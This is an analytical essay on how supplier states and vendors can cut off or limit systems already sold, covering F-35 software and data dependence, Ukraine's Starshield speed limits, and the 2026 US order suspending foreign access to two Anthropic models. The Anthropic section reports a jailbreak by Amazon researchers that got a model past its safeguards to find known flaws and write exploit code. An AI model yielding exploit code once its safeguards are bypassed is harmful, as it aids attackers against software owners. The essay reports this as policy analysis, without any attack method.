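The network that carries the files is ALIS, the Autonomic Logistics Information System. Engineers use it to decide when an aircraft needs maintenance and to order parts. Lockheed, quoted by The Aviationist, says it sends information about each aircraft's health and repairs to technicians around the world. It can do this by radio before the jet lands, so that the right part and people are waiting. The data passes between a kit at each squadron and a central point of entry, and a single hub collects the logistics data for all F-35s worldwide.

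An analyst could use maintenance records to estimate how many of a country's aircraft are fit to fly and how hard it has been flying them. The National Audit Office withheld Britain's exact availability rates from its report on grounds of national security. The American-run programme office must already have those rates, because it sets targets for them and compares them across the world fleet.

Crews also download recordings of foreign radars through ALIS, and these are even more sensitive. TWZ reports that several countries have built firewalls to protect their national data within the network, but says only that these work "at least to a degree". It is therefore hard to judge how much data a partner keeps to itself. The programme is replacing ALIS with ODIN, the Operational Data Integrated Network, partly to rely less on a central hub, because export customers disliked sharing sensitive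 data with the manufacturer.

Neither system can command an F-35 in flight, according to The Aviationist, which was responding to rumours of a "kill switch" that spread after the US froze military aid to Ukraine in 2025. But a fault in ALIS can ground aircraft. In June 2017, US Marine Corps squadrons at Yuma, Arizona, suspended flying because a new version of ALIS was not properly tracking wear on engine components, so nobody could be sure which parts were near the end of their safe life.

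British engineers told the National Audit Office that ALIS had improved but still logged them out several times a day. In July 2025 the programme office had set no date for moving Britain to ODIN, and ALIS was still in use when DOT&E reviewed the programme for the 2025 fiscal year in *F-35 Lightning II*. The review found that testers had carried out only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests on the F-35, mainly because the team had lost staff. DOT&E urged the programme to correct known weaknesses in ALIS before moving the old software onto ODIN. Britain does not own the system, so it has to rely on the programme office for those corrections.

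### Refusing an update and ordering one

Other buyers, like Britain, can put off new software for the aircraft itself. UK Defence Journal reports that Lockheed told the Swiss the jet and its weapons keep working without updates. Delaying can be useful because new versions sometimes work less well than old ones. During the 2025 fiscal year, testers wrote 17 reports on faults in version 30R08, many concerning functions that had worked in earlier versions. They classed six of the faults as the most severe kind. An air force could sensibly keep the older software until the faults were fixed.

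Staying on an older version indefinitely has drawbacks for a country. The programme intends 30R08 to be the last version for the computers that nearly all F-35s now carry, although it has not finally decided. New capabilities will then require a set of hardware called Technology Refresh 3. A country that declines this hardware will keep a working fighter but will not get the improvements. Each older version that stays in service also adds work for the reprogramming laboratories, which have to build and test mission data for every combination of hardware and software still flying.

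The buyer has much less power to get an update delivered. In 2013 Britain expected the full Block 4 set of improvements by 2022. In 2023 American government auditors put the date at 2029, and the programme office now expects 2033. The office's plan for the 30R08 software allowed for three rounds of development and a release in March 2023. By the end of September 2025 developers had gone through at least thirteen, and squadrons still didn't have the software. DOT&E concluded that no new combat capability had reached the fleet in fiscal year 2025.

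The Americans were waiting for the same improvements, so the supplier was not withholding them from foreign customers. But Britain still had to wait and could do little to speed up the work. It pays 4.6 per cent of the programme's shared costs, including those of upgrades, while the United States pays 81.9 per cent. Britain also received no new aircraft between November 2023 and December 2024, largely because the Technology Refresh 3 software was not ready. It could have received jets earlier only by accepting reduced capability and upgrading them later.

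### Waiting for two missiles

Britain's own missiles for the F-35, Spear 3 and Meteor, have to fit into this timetable. The National Audit Office gives the Block 4 delays as one reason they have slipped from December 2024 to the early 2030s. Meteor is already in service on other aircraft, so the missile is not causing the delay. Italy also wants Meteor for its F-35s, but even two partners together have not won it higher priority. According to Molinelli, Meteor first flew on an F-35B in 2024, on an instrumented US Marine Corps jet. Britain's supplier planned guided trials of Spear 3 from a Typhoon in Sweden, where it did not have to wait for a place in the F-35 programme.

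It is less clear how much of the delay to Spear 3 the United States caused. National Security Journal repeats a press account of a British parliamentary report, according to which the missile is ready but must wait until 2031 for Block 4, which is five years late. The National Audit Office expects Block 4 two years later still and does not treat the missile as ready. It says the supplier had too few qualified people and the programme is also waiting for a key component from the United States. The audit office's account is better evidence because it is based on the ministry's own data. If it is right, complete control over the F-35's software would at best have let Britain fit the missile as soon as it was finished.

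Until Meteor and Spear 3 arrive, Britain can use American AIM-120D missiles in place of Meteor if it has enough of them. For ground attack, the F-35 carries the Paveway IV bomb, whose range is too short to make up for the lack of Spear 3. Britain's F-35 programme team asked for money to buy Small Diameter Bombs, another American weapon, but the ministry had not provided it by July 2025. In October, the Public Accounts Committee asked for a clear plan to cover the gap before Spear 3 arrives in *The UK's F-35 stealth fighter capability*, as UK Defence Journal's *MPs warn F-35 jet faces critical gaps and rising costs* recounts. The government replied in January 2026, and the ministry was still writing to the committee about its recommendations at the end of April. The delay has given Britain a reason to buy more American weapons for an aircraft on which it had planned to use its own.

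### Data, people and the code

A speaker from RUSI, a British defence think tank, told the Financial Times in 2025 that many F-35 customers have "a dependency on the mission data files" (RUSI's *Will Lockheed's F-35 become a casualty of Donald Trump?* (2025)). Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, accepts this but thinks it is easy to exaggerate. He argues that mission data isn't the main problem for a country that also relies on the United States for targeting, long-range communications, satellite intelligence and munitions. His objection is fair, and it also applies to the laboratories, because even skilled programmers can't write an entry for a radar that nobody on their side has recorded. A place at Eglin is therefore worth most to a country that gathers its own signals.

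The source code that Britain argued over for years would do little to solve the problem Andrle's pilots had. They needed a recording of the unfamiliar signal and people who could turn it into new data and load it onto the aircraft. An air force faces that problem whenever an opponent changes a radar, but needs to rewrite the program far less often. Access to the data and staff in the laboratory can therefore matter more from day to day than the code. Neither Britain nor Denmark has the F-35's source code. When a radar changes, though, Britain has forty people in Florida who can start on the new entry themselves, under American rules, while Denmark has to ask the Americans to write it.

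## When have suppliers cut off or limited a system already delivered?

A Danish squadron gets its new entry only if the Americans at Eglin keep doing the work. The United States has withdrawn support from partners several times since 2019. It can stop a service at once, as it did with intelligence for Ukraine. It can also stop sending parts and updates, so that the buyer's equipment declines over months or years. The supplier state or the vendor can also impose a limit without telling the buyer, who finds out when something fails. A buyer can prepare for the slow decline by stocking spare parts, but it can't store warnings of future Russian missile launches.

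### Turkey pays for jets it never receives

In 2019 the US government, with support from the other partner countries, removed Turkey from the F-35 programme, mainly because Turkey had bought the S-400, a Russian anti-aircraft missile system. TWZ reports that Turkey had already paid for jets, parts and other equipment that its air force then could not collect. Turkish companies, which had been major subcontractors for years, also lost their places in the supply chain.

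Turkey's removal from the F-35 program is the clearest example of the United States shutting a NATO ally out of a weapon it had bought. But this was a refusal to deliver. Turkey had no F-35 squadrons at home, so the case offers little evidence of how quickly a working fleet would decline without American support.

Doing a share of the manufacturing gives a buyer limited protection against being cut off. Greg Bagwell, a former RAF officer quoted by TWZ, calls the dependence between Britain and the United States partly "a two way street", because British industry is deeply involved in American programmes. In 2023 BAE Systems earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States and 26 per cent in Britain. Washington might hesitate to cut Britain off because of those figures, but they also show how much BAE would lose if it did.

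Turkey knew that its purchase of Russian S-400 air defence systems had led to its removal from the F-35 programme. In March 2025 it was still negotiating with the United States to return. It was also developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024.

### The F-35 "kill switch"

That same month the US government abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. According to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026), the White House was trying to force progress in peace talks. Wolfgang Ischinger, a former head of the Munich Security Conference, told the German newspaper Bild that Washington had restricted Ukraine's F-16 fighters too. If it did the same to Germany's F-35s, he said, Germany might consider cancelling its order. Washington later resumed sharing intelligence, and by October 2026 Ukraine was again using American data on Russian missile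 launches.

The cut-off revived an old rumour that the F-35 contains a "kill switch", a hidden means of disabling an ally's aircraft from a distance. According to The Aviationist, some people claimed online that the jet's code concealed a backdoor. On 5 March Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, said, "We have no indication that this is possible." Two days later the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jet by interfering with its electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence. Lockheed Martin responded on 8 March by pointing journalists to the Belgian and Swiss statements. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 programme office said, "There is no kill switch."

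These denials are not equally strong evidence. Vansina said only that Belgium had no sign of a switch. Neither Belgium nor Switzerland has the source code, so neither could have ruled out a switch by reading it. Lockheed knows the software far better than its customers do, yet its denial cited them. The programme office was in a position to know, but it also wants allies to keep buying the jet.

Still, the denials are probably true. TWZ found no evidence of a switch in any country's F-35s. It also points out that grounding a customer's jets through the logistics network, if feasible at all, would breach the contract and could endanger the rest of the fleet. The United States flies far more F-35s than anyone else, and an enemy that discovered a built-in switch might be able to use it against American aircraft.

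Tyler Rogoway, TWZ's editor, argued that Washington doesn't need a kill switch. If the supplier stops supporting an advanced weapon, he wrote, "it will wither away". For the F-35, this would happen partly through maintenance. Lockheed and the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, hold key data rights and can limit others' work on the jet. Many of its electronic components arrive sealed. When one fails, the owner has to send it to a designated facility because nobody in the owner's country knows how to repair it. The stealth coating also needs special facilities. The United States could also block access to its satellite communications.

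An air force that lost American support for its F-35s could use up its stock of parts and then strip some jets to keep others flying. It isn't clear how long that would last. TWZ expects any fleet to become unusable quickly, while The Aviationist says the jets would remain flyable but would be much harder to maintain and less able to fight. Neither prediction has been tested, because no country has yet lost support for F-35s it was operating. Britain was short of parts even with full American support, which makes TWZ's prediction more plausible.

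Justin Bronk's objection also applies here. He argues that an air force that relies on the United States for targeting, satellites and munitions has bigger problems than the F-35's software. RUSI's *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025) quotes his estimate that complete independence from the Americans would take "probably a decade of vast investment". Buying different jets would not achieve it. Germany, for example, chose the F-35 partly to carry American nuclear bombs, which stay in American custody until just before use, so in that role it would depend on Washington whichever aircraft it flew. The cut-off in Ukraine also supports Bronk's argument, since Washington pressured Kyiv mainly by withholding intelligence and aid.

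### The Dutch idea of a jailbreak

In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested on a radio podcast that if the United States ever blocked upgrades, the F-35's software could in theory be altered, much as people "jailbreak" a smartphone to get round the maker's restrictions. Aviation A2Z, a trade site that reported the remark second-hand, also collected objections to it.

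Anyone jailbreaking the F-35 would have to defeat its encryption, its authentication checks and anti-tampering safeguards that might disable components or alert the authorities. A mistake in the new software could ground the fleet or kill a pilot. Even if the Dutch succeeded, they would still need American engines and spare parts. Lockheed might also take legal action against them, and they might be excluded from later official upgrades.

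Dutch engineers would also have to show that the F-35's software was still safe after they had changed it without the manufacturer's help, probably during a crisis with Washington. Britain's Chinook Mk3 helicopters stayed in storage for years because nobody could show that even their unaltered software was safe. Tuinman may have meant the remark mainly as reassurance, since the Netherlands is still replacing its F-16s with F-35s.

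### Ukraine's drones meet a speed limit

Ukraine's experience in October 2026 was closer to what the rumours had described, but it involved a satellite network. Starlink is a satellite internet service from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Starshield is a more heavily encrypted version that SpaceX developed for governments, and the Pentagon is its biggest customer. Ukrainian forces use ordinary Starlink mostly for communications and data, according to Cook. Their drone pilots use Starshield to fly interceptors into Russian attack drones and to strike depots and command posts up to 125 miles from the front line.

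Relations between Kyiv and Washington were already poor. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a tense meeting in Miami on 9 October. Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law, and the envoy Steve Witkoff told Ukrainian officials that Washington was frustrated by Ukraine's continued strikes on Russian oil refineries. Trump blamed the strikes for high energy prices, which were hurting his party before the midterm elections. American officials privately threatened to stop sending Ukraine intelligence about Russian missile launches.

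On the night of 13 to 14 October, Starshield terminals began losing their connections when they moved fast. A defence ministry official said the armed forces had received no notice. *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026) collects reports from the following days, in which terminals dropped out at speeds from 72 to 161 kilometres an hour, depending on the vehicle and the unit. One army corps lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds at a time at 110 to 120 kilometres an hour and cancelled some missions. Drones that flew more slowly were harder to launch and easier to shoot down.

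The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military communications, soon put the limit at 100 miles an hour (about 160 kilometres an hour). Ukraine then sent vehicles with Starshield terminals into other parts of Europe, where the terminals worked normally at speed. This inexpensive test was useful because a defect in the terminals would have shown up in both places. It could not rule out a network fault confined to Ukraine. But a cap at exactly 100 miles an hour looks deliberate, although the early failures at lower speeds fit that explanation less well.

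Accounts of the damage vary. The commander of one strike unit said all operations were on hold and compared the effect to a nuclear strike. Andrii Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's Third Army Corps, later said the changes had affected military operations only briefly and that civilians had suffered more. Russia's jet-powered drones fly at about 400 kilometres an hour, and an interceptor that loses its connection above 161 kilometres an hour can't catch them. In November Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, blamed the limit for successful Russian attacks on electrical substations.

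On 24 October Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, said the Starlink speed limits had ended. The ministry was recording stable connections at more than 400 kilometres an hour, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown* (2026). Khmara credited "direct dialogue" with Washington and Zelensky's diplomacy.

On 12 November, less than three weeks after the limits were eased, Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026) reported that speed limits were again disrupting interceptions across the front line. SpaceX told Kyiv that it had imposed no restrictions and blamed "some kind of technical issue", but Zelensky did not believe this.

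By the end of November the limit seemed to depend on location. Myronyshena (2026), in *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*, quotes a senior member of the Ukrainian military who said that it applied only over Ukrainian land held by Russia. Another military source said that it was causing very heavy losses of medium-range strike drones, such as the FP-2, which can carry up to 200 kilograms. A limit that applied only over occupied land is hard to reconcile with Zelensky's complaint about the substations, since Ukraine would normally defend those over territory it controls. The limit may have narrowed during the month, or some interceptors may need to meet the Russian drones over occupied land. On 6 December the Russian outlet Lenta.ru, relaying the news agency TASS, reported in *Доступ украинских военных к Starshield остался ограниченным* (2026) that Zelensky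 had confirmed that access was still limited.

### Who gave the order?

Ukraine had trouble finding out whom to ask. Musk wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, and that any limit on speed was up to the US military and ultimately the president. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters the order had come from inside the White House and the Pentagon's leaders had received a message to slow the service. Ukrainian officials who called Washington heard the same. But a senior American official said the president had never made such a request.

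A few days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* gave a different account, citing people familiar with the matter. PBS News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026) calls the dispute over who was responsible "a blame game of sorts". Trump said that he hadn't made the decision and that Musk shouldn't be blamed. Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk, while the secretaries of state and defence denied that the administration was involved.

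Musk also accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks, and said SpaceX had closed this "loophole". That might explain a restriction on Starlink, but not one on Starshield, which is a military service.

On 20 November, more than a month after the first failures, a leading Democrat in Congress warned Trump's intelligence chief that Congress would withhold money for SpaceX systems unless the administration and Musk disclosed who had ordered the slowdown (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk's SpaceX without answers*). A foreign customer had little chance of getting an answer that an American legislator with influence over SpaceX's funding could not get. Until Kyiv knew who had decided, it couldn't tell whether to change how it used the terminals, appeal to SpaceX or make a political concession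 to the White House.

Ukraine also said that for several days that October it did not receive vital American intelligence about incoming ballistic missiles. The United States denied holding anything back. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ballistic missile warnings are back, but the Starlink cap stays, Zelenskyy says* that the warnings had returned by 18 October but the Starlink speed limit remained.

### The cases side by side

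| Case | Who decided | Ground | Notice | How soon function fell | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, F-35, 2019 | The US government, with support from other partners | Turkey's purchase of Russian S-400 missiles | Followed a known dispute over the missiles | Turkey never took delivery | Still excluded in March 2025, with talks under way |
| Ukraine, American intelligence, March 2025 | The US government | Pressure to move peace talks forward | Abrupt | At once | Washington resumed sharing |
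| Ukraine, missile warnings, October 2026 | Disputed; the US denied any cut | None admitted; it came during the quarrel over refineries | An earlier private threat | At once, for several days | Warnings had returned by 18 October |
| Ukraine, Starshield, October 2026 | Disputed; sources named the White House or Musk | No agreed explanation | None | Overnight | Lifted by 24 October, after talks with Washington |
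| Ukraine, Starshield, from November 2026 | Disputed; SpaceX denied any restriction | None admitted | None reported | As soon as a drone flew too fast | Still in place in early December |

Services failed much faster than equipment would have. Ukraine's drones, terminals and trained pilots were intact on the morning of 14 October, but many drones could no longer fly fast enough to be effective. By contrast, a country that lost support for its F-35s would have time, perhaps months, to negotiate or look for substitutes.

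Contracts seem to have had little effect on how these cases ended. Turkey had paid for its jets but did not get them. Khmara credited diplomacy for Starshield's recovery, which came in the same week that Russia agreed to resume three-way peace talks with Washington and Kyiv. The limits returned in November, so the earlier diplomacy had evidently not secured a lasting guarantee.

The speed limit was also harder to recognise than a complete shutdown would have been. A terminal that works on the ground and at low speed but fails over certain areas looks at first like it has a technical fault, and SpaceX could describe the problem as one. Ukraine found the limit within hours only because it flies fast drones every day. A peacetime user might not have noticed it for months.

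### How far the record can be trusted

On this record, suppliers rarely cut off close allies. Four of the five rows concern Ukraine, which is not a treaty ally of the United States and was fighting a war with American help while its president quarrelled with Trump in public. Japan and Norway have reason to expect better treatment. About twenty countries have joined the F-35 programme as partners or customers, and the United States has removed one, over a purchase it regarded as a danger to the aircraft.

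The record is a selected sample, however, because journalists write about the dramatic cases and not about the more than 1,100 F-35s that receive their usual support. Quiet pressure also goes unreported, such as a delayed licence or a plan that a ministry drops after a call from Washington. Hidden limits are the most likely to be missing, since a buyer can't complain about one it hasn't found. The five cases show that the United States will use this kind of control, but a buyer can't use them to estimate how likely that is.

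A threat may also change a buyer's behaviour even if the supplier never carries it out. In October Trump declared a ceasefire on energy targets, and for several days there were no recorded Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries, though Moscow disputes this. The American threat over missile intelligence may have contributed to that pause. Ukraine resumed its strikes on 15 October, the day after the Starshield failures began. If somebody in Washington slowed the network to protect the refineries, that did not stop the strikes, at least at first.

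Doubts about continued support can also put the supplier's sales at risk. In March 2025 Portugal's defence minister cited the American position on NATO as a reason to reconsider the F-35, and Canada began reviewing its order for 88 of them. Neither country had lost any support. Richard Aboulafia, an aerospace consultant quoted in *Trump's handling of Ukraine and tariffs* (Neuman, 2025), thought that even a false rumour about a kill switch probably showed a lack of trust. Trump added to the doubts when he said that the United States likes to tone down the fighters it exports by about 10 per cent, because "someday maybe they're not our allies, right?" Buyers cannot tell from this remark which capabilities would be reduced.

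That remark comes from *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026), a newsletter essay that compares the Starshield limit to the F-35. The comparison works for mission data and maintenance, which allies also get from an American-run system, but less well for the aircraft itself, which carries its own software and keeps flying if the connection fails. A hosted AI model is much more like Starshield, because the vendor can restrict it overnight for one customer or region without other customers noticing. A ministry that depends on such a model has no equivalent of a spare-parts stock to keep it running after a cutoff, as foreign users of two Anthropic models discovered in June 2026.

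## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models?

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department ordered it to immediately suspend access by every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using the models, so within hours it disabled both for all customers, including Americans. Its other models kept working.

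The government did not publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

### Who got the models back first

American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic again and allowed it to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). He mentioned no change for Fable 5. Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, so Washington restored access to the more dangerous model first, but only for customers it had approved.

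The approved list had more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, 2026), all of them American (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). But non-American staff at Anthropic and at the approved organisations could also use Mythos 5 (The Decoder, *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*). A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use the model even though the French government's cyber defenders could not.

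According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Some accounts date both events to 30 June. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait a little longer, since Anthropic promised only to reconnect those platforms as quickly as possible.

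Many foreign users of Mythos 5 waited even longer, because the end of the legal ban did not by itself restore their access. Anthropic had been supplying Mythos models through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. When the ban ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations and was still "coordinating" with the government about the other partners, domestic and international.

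### What Amazon's researchers found

Lutnick gave no specific details of the security concern in his first letter. Anthropic inferred the reason from conversations with officials and from a report that it believed had prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

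David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, publicly defended the order as a reluctant last resort, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

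Anthropic gave a very different account. It said the bypass had led Fable 5 to identify a small number of minor software flaws, all previously known, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that no company could launch a frontier model if the government applied this standard to everyone. Its statement of 12 June doesn't mention any request to fix or withdraw Fable 5.

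These tests are good evidence that the material in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But they can't rule out that someone more determined would have got more out of the bypass. Only the safeguards separated Fable's users from the cyber abilities of Mythos, so a small flaw in them could reasonably worry an official more than a similar flaw in a weaker model's safeguards. The government has published no evidence that the bypass gave access to anything more.

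The Commerce Department's later explanation did little to clarify the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control office, told a House committee in July that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, researchers from that body tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the government ordered the models off, though they may still have considered Amazon's bypass serious.

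Many people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But later that month, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, so officials were evidently worried about more than one company. Wingrove and Metz report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed largely out of the talks, which reduced friction.

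The dispute ended after Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raised more false alarms in ordinary programming. A foreign ministry that depended on Fable 5 had no part in this. It could not inspect Amazon's report or check the repair, and it was no better placed than anyone else to know which account was right.

### A law made for chips and blueprints

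Lutnick relied on the Export Administration Regulations, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Kessler's office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, administers them. To act quickly, it can send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The office doesn't have to publish the letter, or consult anyone outside government before sending it.

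Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. This letter was broader than any before it, requiring a licence before Anthropic could provide the two models to any foreign person.

Bloomberg published the text on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the text. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses Fable enabled, or why a provision about those countries should stop a Canadian from using Fable. The other provision lets an agency set interim controls on emerging technology that is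 essential to national security.

It is also unclear whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay on American servers. The department therefore relied partly on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Under this rule, an American company that shows a controlled machine design to a Brazilian engineer in Texas has exported it to Brazil.

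The rule fits Anthropic's foreign researchers quite well, at least those who work directly with the weights. It fits customers badly because they type questions and read answers without ever seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. In 2016 the export control office wrote that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

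The government could answer that using a model reveals more than it seems to. A rival can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, a method known as distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of using. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes compiled programs, although an expert can reconstruct some of the source from them. If the possibility of that laborious reconstruction doesn't turn a compiled program into a controlled release, it's hard to see why distillation should do so for a model.

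Rozenshtein raises another theory, that a dangerous answer might itself be an export, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. But Lutnick's order covered the models, not particular answers. The theory would support a ban on everything Fable might write to a foreigner only if Fable's filters didn't work, which depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

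In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over a network. The bill suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework for the June order plausible on its face. The Harvard essay calls treating an ordinary exchange with the model as a release "a considerable stretch". The order's legal basis looks sound for the model weights, but it looks weak for the service, which is what nearly all customers bought.

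A buyer state's best protection against being cut off from abroad is a copy of the model's weights on its own machines, but delivering that copy would clearly be an export. The US government would have its strongest legal grounds for refusal before the weights were installed, and far less practical power to stop their use afterwards.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control and gave eighteen close allies preferential access, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. Many other allies disliked the rule because it ranked them in a lower tier. In May 2025, when most of its requirements had yet to apply, the Trump administration withdrew the rule and put nothing in its place. The June 2026 order treated all foreigners alike.

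### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The first legal challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use the model (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)) and argued that the order went beyond the statutes it was based on. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)).

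Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's own lawyers, confirms the dismissal. The court therefore never decided whether a prompt from abroad is an export, and the government can use the same reading of the law again. A short cut-off is hard to challenge because it can cause harm and end before a judge rules.

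Contracts offered customers little help. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that customers usually have no remedy against a vendor that withdraws a model because the law requires it, since the vendor has not failed in the ordinary sense and can't fix the problem. Existing plans for dealing with unreliable suppliers had not covered this case.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't need these departments' formal agreement, and that this one had not gone through an interagency review. Diplomats therefore had no guaranteed chance to ask how the order would affect allies such as Britain or Japan before it went out.

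### What allies lost and how they reacted

Most foreign customers lost a general-purpose model they had used for three days. Some had already built it into their work, and Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that stopped mid-task. But customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that already answered Fable's blocked requests, or buy from one of Anthropic's competitors. If the order had come six months later, after agencies had designed and tested procedures around Fable 5, the same outage of eighteen or nineteen days would have caused far more disruption.

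The cyber defenders had more to lose. Since April, Glasswing partners had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find holes in their own software before attackers did. In early June Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, including Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Capital Brief. Mythos 5 was to replace the preview, but Chatham House notes that the ban covered defenders from partner countries. Anthropic's statement exempted all its other models. As worded, that includes Mythos Preview, so some of these defenders may have kept it.

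The Financial Times also reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. The report was premature about ENISA. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* quotes a source close to the talks who said that the two sides were still working out terms. ENISA therefore lost the prospect of access rather than a service it was already using.

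The order made no exception for allies, including Britain, whose government testers had helped check Fable's safeguards before its launch. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister running for president, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight" (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). President Emmanuel Macron, whose country hosted the G7 summit a few days after the shutdown, argued publicly that Europe's governments could not rely on a model that could vanish from one day to the next, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The European Commission was milder, with a spokesperson saying that any measures should not discriminate against international partners, according to a Reuters report relayed by VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*.

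A week before the order, the president issued a memorandum on AI and national security that tells American agencies to make sure no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly change an AI system their people depend on. Just Security's essay says the government then made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum forbids any vendor to do to the United States.

Few governments turned away from American AI in response. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains and critical minerals, in the last week of June, while the restrictions were still in force. On 1 July the European Commission said that it looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and that it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf,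 an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help set the controls, so that they would apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company, thought governments were deciding to work with the American system where they could and otherwise build alternatives.

Macron's warning was strong, but France could not simply act on it because no French model was among the most capable. Over the following weeks, Commission officials instead asked for more access.

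### Who decides now

After the ban ended, Axios reported that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access whenever it saw fit. In the following months, the administration also gained more say over who receives the most cyber-capable models.

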